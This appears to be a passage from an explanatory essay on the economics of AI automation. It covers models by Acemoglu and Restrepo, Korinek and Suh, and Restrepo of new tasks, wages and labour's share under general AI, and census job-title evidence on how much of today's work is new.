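In this model, entrepreneurs invent new work because workers have become cheap, whereas in some accounts displaced workers look for something the machine does badly. Neither the entrepreneurs nor the workers need to plan for employment as a whole. But Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is "no guarantee" that this incentive is strong enough, and several conditions weaken or remove it.

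Cheap machinery is the most serious obstacle to the creation of new tasks. If the machine's cost falls from $10 to $3 an hour while the wage stays at $20, the new task still costs $5 when a worker does it, but the old one costs only $3 when a machine does it. Nobody has a reason to create the new task unless the wage falls below $12. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if machines become cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy automates every task.

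The force also does not reverse a lasting change in how easy automation is to invent. After a one-time burst of inventions, the economy returns to its earlier steady state. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent, perhaps because AI helps researchers, the economy settles at a new steady state with a smaller gap between *I* and *N*. People still have work and new tasks still appear, but if the gap settles at 0.1, machines do 90 percent of current tasks from then on. The current-work definition is then permanently satisfied, even though the list of tasks keeps changing.

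Even where the force works, firms may automate more than is good for society. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, which may be more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays $20 to someone whose next best job pays $14. A machine costing $16 saves the firm $4, but it uses $16 of resources to replace labor worth $14 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that markets where workers earn such a premium tend to produce too much automation. Their steady state is also an average over the whole workforce. In a version with two levels of skill, high-skilled workers move into new tasks first, so inequality rises while the tasks are not yet standard enough for other workers to learn.

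### Acemoglu on the new tasks AI may bring

The 2018 model treats every new task as a gain. Acemoglu drops this assumption in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024). Most of the paper estimates how much AI will raise productivity in existing tasks. He multiplies the share of tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years, just under 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent, and gets a gain in total productivity of no more than 0.66 percent over the decade. Those inputs come from studies of 2023 models and are now badly out of date, but his points about new tasks do not depend on them.

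One implication of these models is that making people better at their existing tasks is a poor substitute for giving them new ones. AI may increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers more productive in certain tasks, if it creates no new tasks for them. Their higher productivity can lower the price of what they sell, and much of the gain then goes to their customers.

He also argues that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. To show how an economist could account for these, he uses an experiment in which social media users wanted about $53 a month on average to leave a platform on their own, but would have paid about $19 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Treating the first figure as revenue and the second as harm, he calculates that manipulative tasks worth 2 percent of GDP would lower welfare by 0.72 percent.

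*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a LessWrong post, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect the harms of AI to resemble those of social media, or to expect bad new tasks to outweigh good ones. It adds that he leaves new tasks out of his final productivity figure. The objection to his 0.72 percent estimate is fair, since he worked out an example of harm and none of benefit. But his abstract claims only that some new tasks may have negative value, which is hard to dispute.

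Harmful tasks also complicate the charter's phrase "economically valuable". Someone pays for manipulation, so it counts as valuable work under the current-work definition. An economy could create many such tasks, and a system would score higher for being able to do them. The model would also show high employment, because *N* − *I* includes harmful tasks such as fraud as well as useful ones such as nursing.

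Acemoglu has been pessimistic about where AI is heading for some time. In *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda* (Project Syndicate, November 2024), he warned of a possible outcome with "none of the transformative potential of AI" but all of the displacement, misinformation and manipulation. He wants to change the direction of invention.

### The case for AI that creates work

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI developers should aim to create tasks for people instead of pursuing general AI. David Autor is a labour economist at MIT, and Simon Johnson shared the Nobel prize with Acemoglu. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable. By this test most useful inventions are doubtful cases, as a shorter version for policymakers, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker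 AI*, illustrates with examples drawn mostly from electrical work:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers more effective at existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automates workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
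| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts | Up or down |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Up |

They consider only the last kind "unambiguously pro-worker". In the 2018 model's terms, the robot raises *I* and fibre optics raises *N*.

Their longest example concerns aircraft mechanics, of whom the United States had 161,000 in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and certification. The second advises a trained mechanic on diagnosis and fills in the paperwork. It lets mechanics handle rarer faults but may expose experienced ones to competition from beginners. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is new work with few people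 to do it, and supports them on the job.

Acemoglu and colleagues' description of the third tool leaves a difficulty unresolved. An AI that can teach spacecraft maintenance and give advice during a repair already has much of the knowledge the new task requires. It lacks the physical ability to do the repair and whatever judgement the mechanic contributes. If robotics supplies the physical ability, the tool that moved people into the new task will have a head start in automating it. People may still gain for decades, but how long automation lags would then depend on progress in robots and on how much of the mechanic's judgement proves hard to copy.

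Acemoglu and colleagues do answer the general worry that an AI able to act like an expert could simply replace experts. They accept that it sometimes will, and they think AI will probably automate core roles in customer service, driving, translation, coding and medical diagnosis, among others. But they argue that AI will more often work better as a collaborator. An automation tool has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its errors. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A collaboration tool can be useful despite many faults, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making a diagnosis.

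The reliability argument is strongest for work like surgery, where one error can be fatal. It is weaker for the large amount of work in which errors are easy to correct, since employers already tolerate human errors and will accept them from a machine that costs much less. The argument also depends on how reliable AI is now. If systems become reliable enough to work unattended, the stethoscope comparison no longer applies, because the AI would be making the diagnosis.

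Acemoglu and colleagues blame incentives and ideology for developers' pursuit of automation even if new tasks are better for workers. Leading firms expect to earn more by automating expertise than by making it more valuable, and computer scientists regard general AI as their highest goal. The nine policies they propose include bringing taxes on hiring and training into line with taxes on equipment and software, funding worker-friendly AI in health care and education, and giving workers legal rights over the use of their expertise. In the 2018 model, these policies would shift the rewards for inventors from *I* towards *N*. However, Acemoglu doubts that firms could easily make large profits from automation without general AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that for huge productivity gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI".

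The economist Joshua Gans doubts that the aim of pro-worker AI is clear enough to guide anyone. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he says he too wants technology that raises welfare and makes incomes more equal, but that after reading a paper that claims to define pro-worker AI, he still does not know what it is. The mechanics' second tool shows the problem, since it is good for beginners and possibly bad for veterans, and a developer could not tell in advance which effect would be larger. Creating new tasks is a clearer aim, but by Acemoglu's earlier argument, a new task can be good for the workers who do it and bad for everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always coincide.

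Acemoglu and colleagues also use two definitions of general AI. They quote OpenAI's charter, but when they criticise the field's ideology they describe AGI as machines that "exceed all human capabilities". A machine could meet the charter's definition on a fixed list of tasks while people kept a large advantage in new ones, as in the table of *N* and *I*. Machines that exceeded every human capability would outperform people at every task, including the new ones that Acemoglu and colleagues want AI to create. Their proposal therefore assumes that developers can be steered away from such machines, or that such machines are far off.

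### What the model can and cannot show

The 2018 model shows that employment can stay stable during rapid automation. If machines can now do 90 percent of the tasks of 25 years ago, it does not follow that 90 percent of workers have lost their jobs, or even that labour's share of income has fallen. Steady employment is also no evidence that automation has stalled, because *I* may have advanced a long way while *N* stayed ahead of it. Historical records are needed to determine whether reinstatement has kept pace with displacement in practice.

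The model cannot show that people will keep the advantage in new tasks, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that advantage from the start. Critics therefore cannot use it to prove that machines will never catch up with new work. The evidence for the assumption comes from machines that could not learn unfamiliar work by themselves, so someone had to invent a way to automate each new task. A system that met the learning definition would remove the delay this caused, as Kohler argues, and *I* would rise with *N*.

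The model also simplifies by placing tasks on a single line, where machines always take the oldest tasks and people always move to the newest. In reality, machines still do badly at cutting hair, an ancient task, while AI systems write code for software that is only a few years old. This affects the moving-target argument because, if AI turns out to be better at new office work than at old manual work, people may keep their jobs by staying in old tasks or moving back to them. A definition of general AI that covers all valuable work would then remain unmet because machines could not do some old tasks, whether or not new ones appeared. Economists would need a model in which machines can reach the newest task before people do.

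## Economic models in which machines can do every task

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people stay employed because they do each new task for years before machines can. Two later models leave out new tasks by assuming that the list of tasks is complete and never changes. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) traces wages as machines come close to doing every task, and Restrepo works out what happens to an economy once they can do them all. In both models, people still have jobs at the end, even without new tasks.

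### Tasks ordered by the computing power they need

Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can perform. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, tasks lie on a line, and machines can do every task up to a frontier that advances with technology. But Korinek and Suh order tasks by the computing power a machine needs rather than by age. This order differs from how hard people find the tasks. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

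The tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are much smaller than those in job descriptions. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists teaching economic theories as one task of economists. Korinek and Suh split it into pieces such as recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and reading students' faces. They call these pieces atomistic tasks and assume that the set never changes. On this view, innovation creates new jobs by recombining old pieces. Their example is prompt engineering, which involves deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.

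If Korinek and Suh are right, the moving-target argument applies to jobs but not to the pieces that make them up. A system that could do every piece could also do new jobs, provided it could combine the pieces. They include planning among the pieces, but planning a lecture and planning a two-month project may be different pieces. Their list would also be hard to use as a test because nobody has written it down. The ten cognitive components of Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to such a list.

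Even if the set of pieces is fixed, their weights can change, so new jobs could still lower the machines' share of current work, as in Majumdar's argument. The model rules this out by keeping the weights constant. The weights stop mattering only when machines can do every piece.

### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh measure machinery in units that each do as much as one worker at any task below the frontier. They treat tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another, just as extra flour cannot replace missing eggs. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the units of machinery and *L* the number of workers. Firms spread the machinery over the tasks that machines can do and the workers over the rest. A worker then earns more than a unit of machinery as long as

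*K* / Φ > *L* / (1 − Φ).

Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each worker, and the full set of tasks has size 1. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the density of machinery on those tasks is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the density of labour on the remaining tasks is 1/0.2 = 5. Labour is scarce, so it is expensive. When machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, about 91 percent, both densities are 11. Beyond that point, firms put some workers back on tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of machinery.

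Wages rise for most of this path and then fall sharply. In a version with very strong complements, they peak when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. Output grows elevenfold over the whole path. Wages would be at a record just before they collapse, so high wages are not evidence that machines are far from being able to do every task.

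That example holds the amount of machinery fixed. In the full model, people save and build more machinery, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation advances compared with how quickly people save.

### Whether human work has a maximum complexity

The result of the race depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh point out that it may, because a brain has finite computing capacity. If it does, an exponentially advancing automation frontier passes the limit in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save.

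If task complexity has no limit, there are always tasks left for people, and their wages depend on how fast machines automate tasks. With the paper's parameter values, wages grow forever if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if they take over more. Below 9 percent, wages grow as fast as output, and labour's share of income settles above zero. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share tends to zero. For example, at 12 percent, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent. (In the paper's proposition, labour's share tends to one in this range, but this contradicts the paper's own growth rates.)

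Korinek and Suh simulate four paths, each starting with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income:

| Path | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
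| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

At the start, machines can already do "most" tasks by number, although workers earn two thirds of income. On the business-as-usual path, machines pass Togelius's threshold of 90 percent after about 137 years, while wages keep growing. These shares again cover all machines together. On the two AGI paths, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 and stays there, while output grows by 18 percent a year. The fall in wages makes nobody poor in this model because one household owns all the machinery, but it would make people poor if a minority owned the machines.

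None of the paper's five extensions adds new tasks. The closest includes "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society keeps for people although machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing after full automation became possible. The loss of output is small at first but grows, and a policy that holds back automation to maximise wage growth eventually gives up almost all of the economy's potential output.

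Another extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then fall to the level of machines in finite time even if human work has no maximum complexity. With minerals earning 10 percent of income, wages on the business-as-usual path peak after about ten years. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress raises what both people and machines produce.

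Korinek and Suh's simulations are illustrative, and they chose the 5- and 20-year periods to match a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. More recent work includes *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the partial automation of cognitive work up to 2030.

### Work measured in computing power

Restrepo begins with a set, Ω, that lists every kind of valuable work. People or computers can do each kind, ω, and the amount done is

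*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω) / α(ω),

where *L* is labour, *Q* is computing power and α is the computing power needed to match one worker. If α is 10, three workers and 50 units of computing power do 3 + 5 = 8 units of work. If α is infinite, machines cannot do that work at all.

Restrepo says that an economy has developed AGI when α, the computing power needed to do a unit of work, is finite for every kind of work. He assumes separately that total computing power grows without limit. His definition therefore covers whether people know how to do the work with machines, but not whether doing so is affordable. A system that needed every data centre in the world to cut one person's hair would meet his definition, but it would fail the learning definition, which requires machines to be as cheap as people.

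The premise covers physical work, because computers can control machinery, and Restrepo counts the energy as part of *Q*. He also applies it to work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that emulates the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and doubts that many patients would insist on a person. On this view, any lack of warmth would make α high but still finite.

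Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that machines can never do some physical work that growth depends on. Labour's share of income then settles at a positive constant. This gives a reason to doubt that AGI in Restrepo's sense will arrive, but it does not contradict his conclusions about what would happen if it did.

Restrepo's model divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while both stay limited. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the paper,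 Benzell and Fradkin discuss why the word "bottleneck" confused other economists, who normally use it for the one step in a process that AI cannot do, such as giving it a bank account number. In Restrepo's model, bottlenecks are the work that AI is certain to take on.

To see why, suppose that AI systems produced all the energy, only people delivered it, and both tasks were bottlenecks. Computing power would keep growing while the number of workers did not, so undelivered energy would pile up. Delivery would eventually become valuable enough to justify moving some computing power to it, however much it required, as long as the amount was finite. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines eventually do all of them, sometimes alongside people. Machines may never do some supplementary work, because the computing power always earns more elsewhere.

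This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that machines and people should specialise. Restrepo replies that in David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. A very large country, which corresponds to AI in this model, can make both goods and set their relative price.

### The limit on wages and on labour's share

Once machines do all bottleneck work, the computing power that a worker saves sets a limit on the wage. For a person with skill *s*,

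*W*(*s*) ≤ *A* × CEU(*s*).

*A* is the value of the output that one more unit of computing power produces. CEU(*s*), the compute-equivalent of the skill, is the largest α, or computing power needed to replace the person, among the kinds of work that the person can do. The wage equals its upper limit, *A* × CEU(*s*), if machines also do the work with the largest α, and is lower if only people do it.

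Suppose that replicating an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce output worth $40. No hospital would pay a nurse more than $40 an hour. If nursing is a bottleneck, the wage settles at $40, because at any lower wage hospitals would hire nurses and free the computing power for other uses. Now suppose that replicating an hour of a potter's work also takes $40 of computing power, but there are enough potters that customers pay only $25 an hour. Nobody uses computers to do the potters' work, although they could, and potters keep their jobs at $25 an hour.

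In this model, people whose skills compete with machines therefore move to the tasks that take machines the most computing power. This resembles Togelius's picture of displaced workers looking for what machines do badly, except that machines in the model can also do the work people move to.

The same limit applies to labour as a whole. If *n* people each have a compute-equivalent of *c*, labour's share of income is at most

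*nc* / (*Q* + *nc*).

The number of people is roughly fixed and *Q* grows without limit, so labour's share tends to zero. Suppose there are five billion workers and replicating each one takes 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range Restrepo gives for a human brain. Replicating all of them would then take 5 × 10^25 operations a second. If the economy's computers perform 5 × 10^27, they can do the work of 500 billion people, and labour's share is at most about 1 percent.

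The assumption about each worker matters a great deal. Restrepo gives the brain's capacity as 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. With the economy's computing power held at 5 × 10^27, the limits are:

| Computing power needed to replicate one worker (operations a second) | Highest possible share for labour |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.1% |
| 10^16 | 1% |
| 10^17 | 9% |
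| 10^18 | 50% |

The computing power of a brain also doesn't necessarily determine the cost of replicating a worker. Software might need more computing than a brain to do the same job, or far less, as it does for arithmetic. If it needed less, the limit on the wage would be lower.

The share also depends on how quickly computing power grows. Restrepo puts the economy's current capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate. That is enough to replace 100,000 people at 10^16 for each worker. If someone discovered tomorrow how to do all work with machines, the economy would have AGI by his definition, but almost everyone would keep working because there would be too few computers to replace them. Capacity would have to grow five-million-fold to reach 5 × 10^27. That would take about 60 years at the pace Restrepo reports for 1980 to 2007 (a thousandfold in 27 years), or about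 22 years if capacity doubled every year.

Benzell and Fradkin doubt that the limit is a good guide to the first century after AGI. Benzell thinks there is a more than 90 percent chance that labour's share of income will fall very far within 100 years of AGI, perhaps from 60 percent to between 5 and 20 percent, but a less than 10 percent chance that it will fall below 1 percent. His example of income that a machine cannot earn is a Jewish ceremony in which a father pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly family to redeem a firstborn son. Fradkin suggested a virtual priest, and Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

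Wages can be good even when they are a small share of a very large income. Restrepo proves that total wages in his AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy without AI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Since the economy is already efficient, moving them there cannot raise output, so they must already earn at least as much as they would produce there.

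Restrepo's guarantee is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, and in Korinek and Suh's model the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Both results allow wages to end up well below those of a partly automated economy like today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They add that his guarantee assumes workers receive the value of what they produce, which owners of AI might have the political power to prevent. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee can also fail if people and AI compete for land or materials.

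When he adds AI that does science, his formulas imply that wages rise with technology forever, while labour's share of income still tends to zero. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating all production reliably lowers labour's share but may raise or lower wages.

### Why people may still have jobs

The economist Daniel Susskind describes the path to this kind of economy as task encroachment, in which machines gradually and unpredictably take over one task after another, with no permanent boundary to stop them. Economists used to believe in such a boundary. An influential account from 2003 held that machines could do routine tasks, whose rules people can state, but not tasks that rely on judgement nobody can put into words. Medical diagnosis therefore seemed safe from automation. Machines now diagnose illnesses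 by finding patterns in thousands of earlier cases, without imitating a doctor's judgement.

At the end of this process, machines do every useful task more productively than people. Susskind gives three reasons why paid work might remain even then: comparative advantage, customers' preferences and moral objections to automation.

He illustrates comparative advantage by imagining that Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi would lose a fortune by giving up football to knit, so slower knitters would still find customers. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of how firms combine people and machines. People can keep their jobs even when AI is more productive at every task, because employment depends on the relative price of people and AI. But Susskind acknowledges that the wage may not be enough to live on.

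Customers may also prefer that a person do the work. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and the hope that a human and a computer together would beat a computer alone has failed. Yet human chess is more popular than it has been for decades, because spectators care who makes the moves. A dying patient may want someone who feels their suffering and not only a system that recognises it. Susskind warns against extending this to all personal service. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts and taxpayers accepted tax software because they had dealt with a person only to get the result. Customers might also come to prefer work by AI.

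Many people object on moral grounds to machines sentencing criminals or deciding to fire a weapon. If they object because they think humans decide better, the objection weakens as machines improve. It lasts only if having a human decide matters regardless of the result.

The last two reasons show that the word "task" is ambiguous. If the task in chess is to win games, a computer can do it better than any person, but if the task is to entertain people who want to watch human players, no computer can do it, however capable it becomes. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about athletes, for whom it is hard to imagine any equivalent amount of computing power. If a definition of general AI included such work, every machine would fail it for a reason unrelated to ability. A usable definition therefore has to describe tasks by their results or leave out work that customers value because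 a human does it.

In these models, machines do not necessarily do every task they can do. In Restrepo's economy, displaced people may move to supplementary work that machines could do but do not. They may even take up new jobs, because people are available and the computing power is worth more elsewhere. So if many people are still working in 2040, including in jobs that do not exist today, it will not follow that there are tasks AI cannot do.

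Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines will never do much of today's work, for reasons other than a lack of capability. If all work is a bottleneck, machines end up doing some of every kind. Fortune (2026) therefore overstated his position when it reported him as arguing that most human work will not be automated in an era of AGI.

Employers' response to a large wage rise could help show whether machines cannot do a job or can do it but cost more than people. A large enough rise will lead employers to automate a job that machines can do, but they will pay the higher wage or go without if machines cannot do it. People could remain employed at current wages in either case. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automating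 fell by half every year.

People can also keep their jobs because AI falls slightly short of AGI. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a person holds a job as long as machines cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If every job has five core tasks and machines can do a random 90 percent of all tasks, they can do every core task in only 0.9^5, or 59 percent, of jobs, and people keep the other 41 percent. An economy where people hold 41 percent of jobs could therefore have machines that still cannot do a tenth of tasks, or it could have had AGI for years.

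Under the current-work definition, the share of work that AI does in Restrepo's economy also depends on how one counts work. AI does nearly all of it when measured by income, because labour's share of income tends to zero, but may do much less when measured by occupation, because people could still be working as potters, hotel staff and judges. "Most work" therefore remains ambiguous, as in the bank teller example, even when machines can do everything.

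### If the list of work grows

Restrepo's list of kinds of work, Ω, is finite and never changes. His proof that output grows without limit divides computing power evenly among *N* kinds of work, a step that relies on *N* staying the same. He accepts that future preferences and problems will determine which work is a bottleneck, but his model leaves out the invention of new kinds of work. If new kinds were added, the effect would depend on how much computing power they required.

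If machines can do each new kind of work as soon as it appears, at a cost similar to that of existing work, his main results should still hold. People may do some of the new work, but the limit on their wages would still apply. This is the economy Kohler describes, with an automation lag of zero.

New work might instead take more and more computing power for machines to replicate. In the worked example, suppose computing power doubles and people move to new work that takes twice as much computing power to replicate. Both the numerator and the denominator of the formula double, so labour's highest possible share stays at 1 percent. If this continued, the share would never reach zero, but people would have to keep finding harder work with the same brains. Korinek and Suh's argument for a maximum complexity applies here, since a machine with enough computing power and software as efficient as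 a brain could do anything a brain can.

The moving-target argument depends on the case in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model in which machines learn new work only after a lag. Machines can then eventually do each kind of work at a finite cost, but there may never be a date when they can do all kinds, so they may never meet the open-ended definition. This would matter less if the new work was supplementary, because the economy would grow even before machines learned it. If the new work was a bottleneck, growth would depend on the people who could do it, and their wages would rise until machines learned it. In Restrepo's account of the transition, workers lose their scarcity premium on the day their last task becomes automatable.

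Thompson and colleagues suggest that an economy has AGI when machines can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for output to grow without limit. New supplementary work, such as crafts and sports that people invent, would not change whether an economy meets this definition. However, the definition may be too easy to meet. In the example they use to motivate it, expanding any one task indefinitely is enough for unlimited growth, so a machine that could do only that task would count as AGI. Applying the definition would also require knowing which tasks future growth depends on, which laboratory tests cannot establish.

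How quickly machines learn new work may depend on data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which people who do a task produce the data that machines need to learn it, and data about one task helps with similar ones. If the set of tasks is fixed, even a little of this help leads to full automation in the long run. If the set grows, people keep a temporary advantage in new tasks. When new tasks appear slowly, machines can take over each one soon after it appears because they have plenty of data about similar older tasks. People have more to do when new tasks appear quickly, because the similar tasks are also new and data about them is poor.

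Results in other models depend heavily on what economists assume about new tasks. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 percent without new tasks and about 60 percent when new tasks balance automation. But the simulation defines new tasks as labour-intensive, so it measures the effect of such tasks without showing that they will appear. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) lets the range of tasks expand and finds that the effect on wages depends on whether the added tasks use more labour. Even when they do, machines eventually displace workers if the automation frontier advances disproportionately fast.

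Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose checking the output of AI systems as a candidate for human bottleneck work. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so checking limits growth. In Restrepo's terms, checking would be a bottleneck with a very high α. Machines will eventually do the checking too if α is finite, but if it is infinite, the economy does not have AGI by his definition, however much other work the machines do.

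## What records of job titles show about new work

Economists can assume in a model that people will have new tasks to move to, but they need historical evidence to tell whether people found such tasks in the past. Much of that evidence comes from an index of job titles, a by-product of the census that the US Census Bureau revises about every ten years. Economists compare successive editions and flag the titles that appear for the first time. By one estimate, about 60 percent of Americans who had jobs in 2018 worked under titles that were missing from the 1940 index.

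### How economists count new work

People who fill in a census form describe their job in their own words. Coders at the Census Bureau then assign each answer to one of several hundred occupations, using an index that lists about 35,000 job titles and the occupation each belongs to. When coders repeatedly see a title that matches nothing in the index, they tell their managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. People had done all three jobs earlier, but there were too few of them to justify an entry.

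Many entries are new only in their wording, because the Bureau also renames outdated titles, adds alternative phrasings and drops gendered forms. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) removed such cases from the editions of 1930 to 2018 by using software to find near-matches between editions and then checking the results by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or an educational requirement. For example, they rejected "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already in the index. They also searched digitised books for the titles they kept, and found that a typical title entered the index around or shortly before the peak of its use in print.

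Public census files give the number of people in each occupation but not the number who hold each title, so economists have to estimate it. Jeffrey Lin, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, pioneered the usual method. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, he assumes that 5 percent of its workers do new work.

In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), Lin found that new work was more common in places that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. The working-paper version, Lin (2009), gives national estimates. In 1980, 8.5 percent of workers did work that was missing from the 1965 catalogue of occupations. The share was 8.2 percent in 1990, compared with the 1977 catalogue, and 4.4 percent in 2000, compared with the 1990 one. The lower figure for 2000 does not show that new work was declining, because Lin took the first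 two figures from a Labor Department dictionary of occupations and the third from the census index, and the editions he compared were 12, 14 and 10 years apart.

### How much of today's work is new

Autor and colleagues got the 60 percent figure by applying Lin's method to eight decades of the census index. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs such as machining and assembly. If the 60 percent figure is correct, it strongly supports the claim that work changes a great deal within a lifetime.

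The same four economists later tested the method by counting workers directly. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used about 18 million confidential survey responses from 2011 to 2023, which included workers' own descriptions of their jobs. They matched each description to the most similar title in the index and found that 18.3 percent of workers held titles added since 1970. Lin's method gave 32.8 percent for the same period.

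The older method overstates new work because it assumes that a new title immediately has as many holders as an old one. The error was largest in sales, where the method gave 45 percent and the direct count 7 percent. In health services, the method understated new work, giving 43 percent where the direct count gave 54 percent. The direct count may be somewhat low because Autor and colleagues counted doubtful matches to new titles as old work.

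They could not check the 60 percent figure this way because changes to the occupation codes prevented them from matching recent answers to titles that entered the index before the 1970s. If Lin's method overstated that figure in the same proportion, the true share of 2018 employment in titles added since 1940 would be about a third. The overstatement is probably smaller for older titles, which have had longer to attract workers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60 percent.

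This uncertainty affects whether a machine would meet a definition of general AI. Suppose a machine could do every job of 1970 and never improved. It could do up to 82 percent of jobs in 2011–2023 by the direct count, or up to 67 percent by Lin's method. Both figures are above half but below a 90 percent threshold. A similar machine that could do every job of 1940 could do at most 40 percent of jobs in 2018 if the published estimate is right, but up to about two thirds if only a third of the work was new. It would fall short of the charter's "most" in the first case but might meet it in the second. All these percentages are upper limits because jobs with old titles changed too.

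### What the new jobs were and who got them

Until 1980, new titles appeared in roughly the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. After 1980 they appeared mainly in highly paid professions, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services. The direct counts show the same shift. They cover titles added since 1930 for the 1950 column, and titles added since 1970 for the recent one:

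| Occupation group | Share of new work in 1950 | Share of new work in 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 26% | 6% |
| Clerical and administrative | 16% | 12% |
| Personal services | 10% | 6% |
| Managers | 8% | 18% |
| Professionals | 7% | 23% |
| Health services | 2% | 10% |
| Technicians | 1% | 12% |
| All others | 30% | 13% |

Among college graduates, new professional jobs fully offset the decline in new middle-paid jobs. Among people without a college education, most of the replacement came from low-paid personal and health services. In the recent data, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county.

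The titles cover many kinds of work. Some are technical, such as "Circuit layout designer" (1990) and "Cybersecurity analyst" (2018). Others describe personal services, such as "Tattooer" (1950), "Hypnotherapist" (1980) and "Technician, fingernail" (2000), or organising events, such as "Conference planner" (1990). A few involve operating a machine, such as "Automatic welding machine operator" (1940) and "Controller, remotely piloted vehicle" (1980).

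None of these studies counts how many of the new titles involve oversight. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to classify about 28,000 new titles by whether technology had given rise to them, and it put 55 percent in that group. Measured by employment, the share was 46 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in 2011–2023. The group includes both wind turbine erectors and database administrators, so its size doesn't show how many people supervise machines. Researchers could ask a model to look for oversight instead, but a title gives little evidence of what a worker does. An "Artificial intelligence specialist" might build systems, run them or check their output. The index was also last updated in 2018, so it has no titles from after ChatGPT's release.

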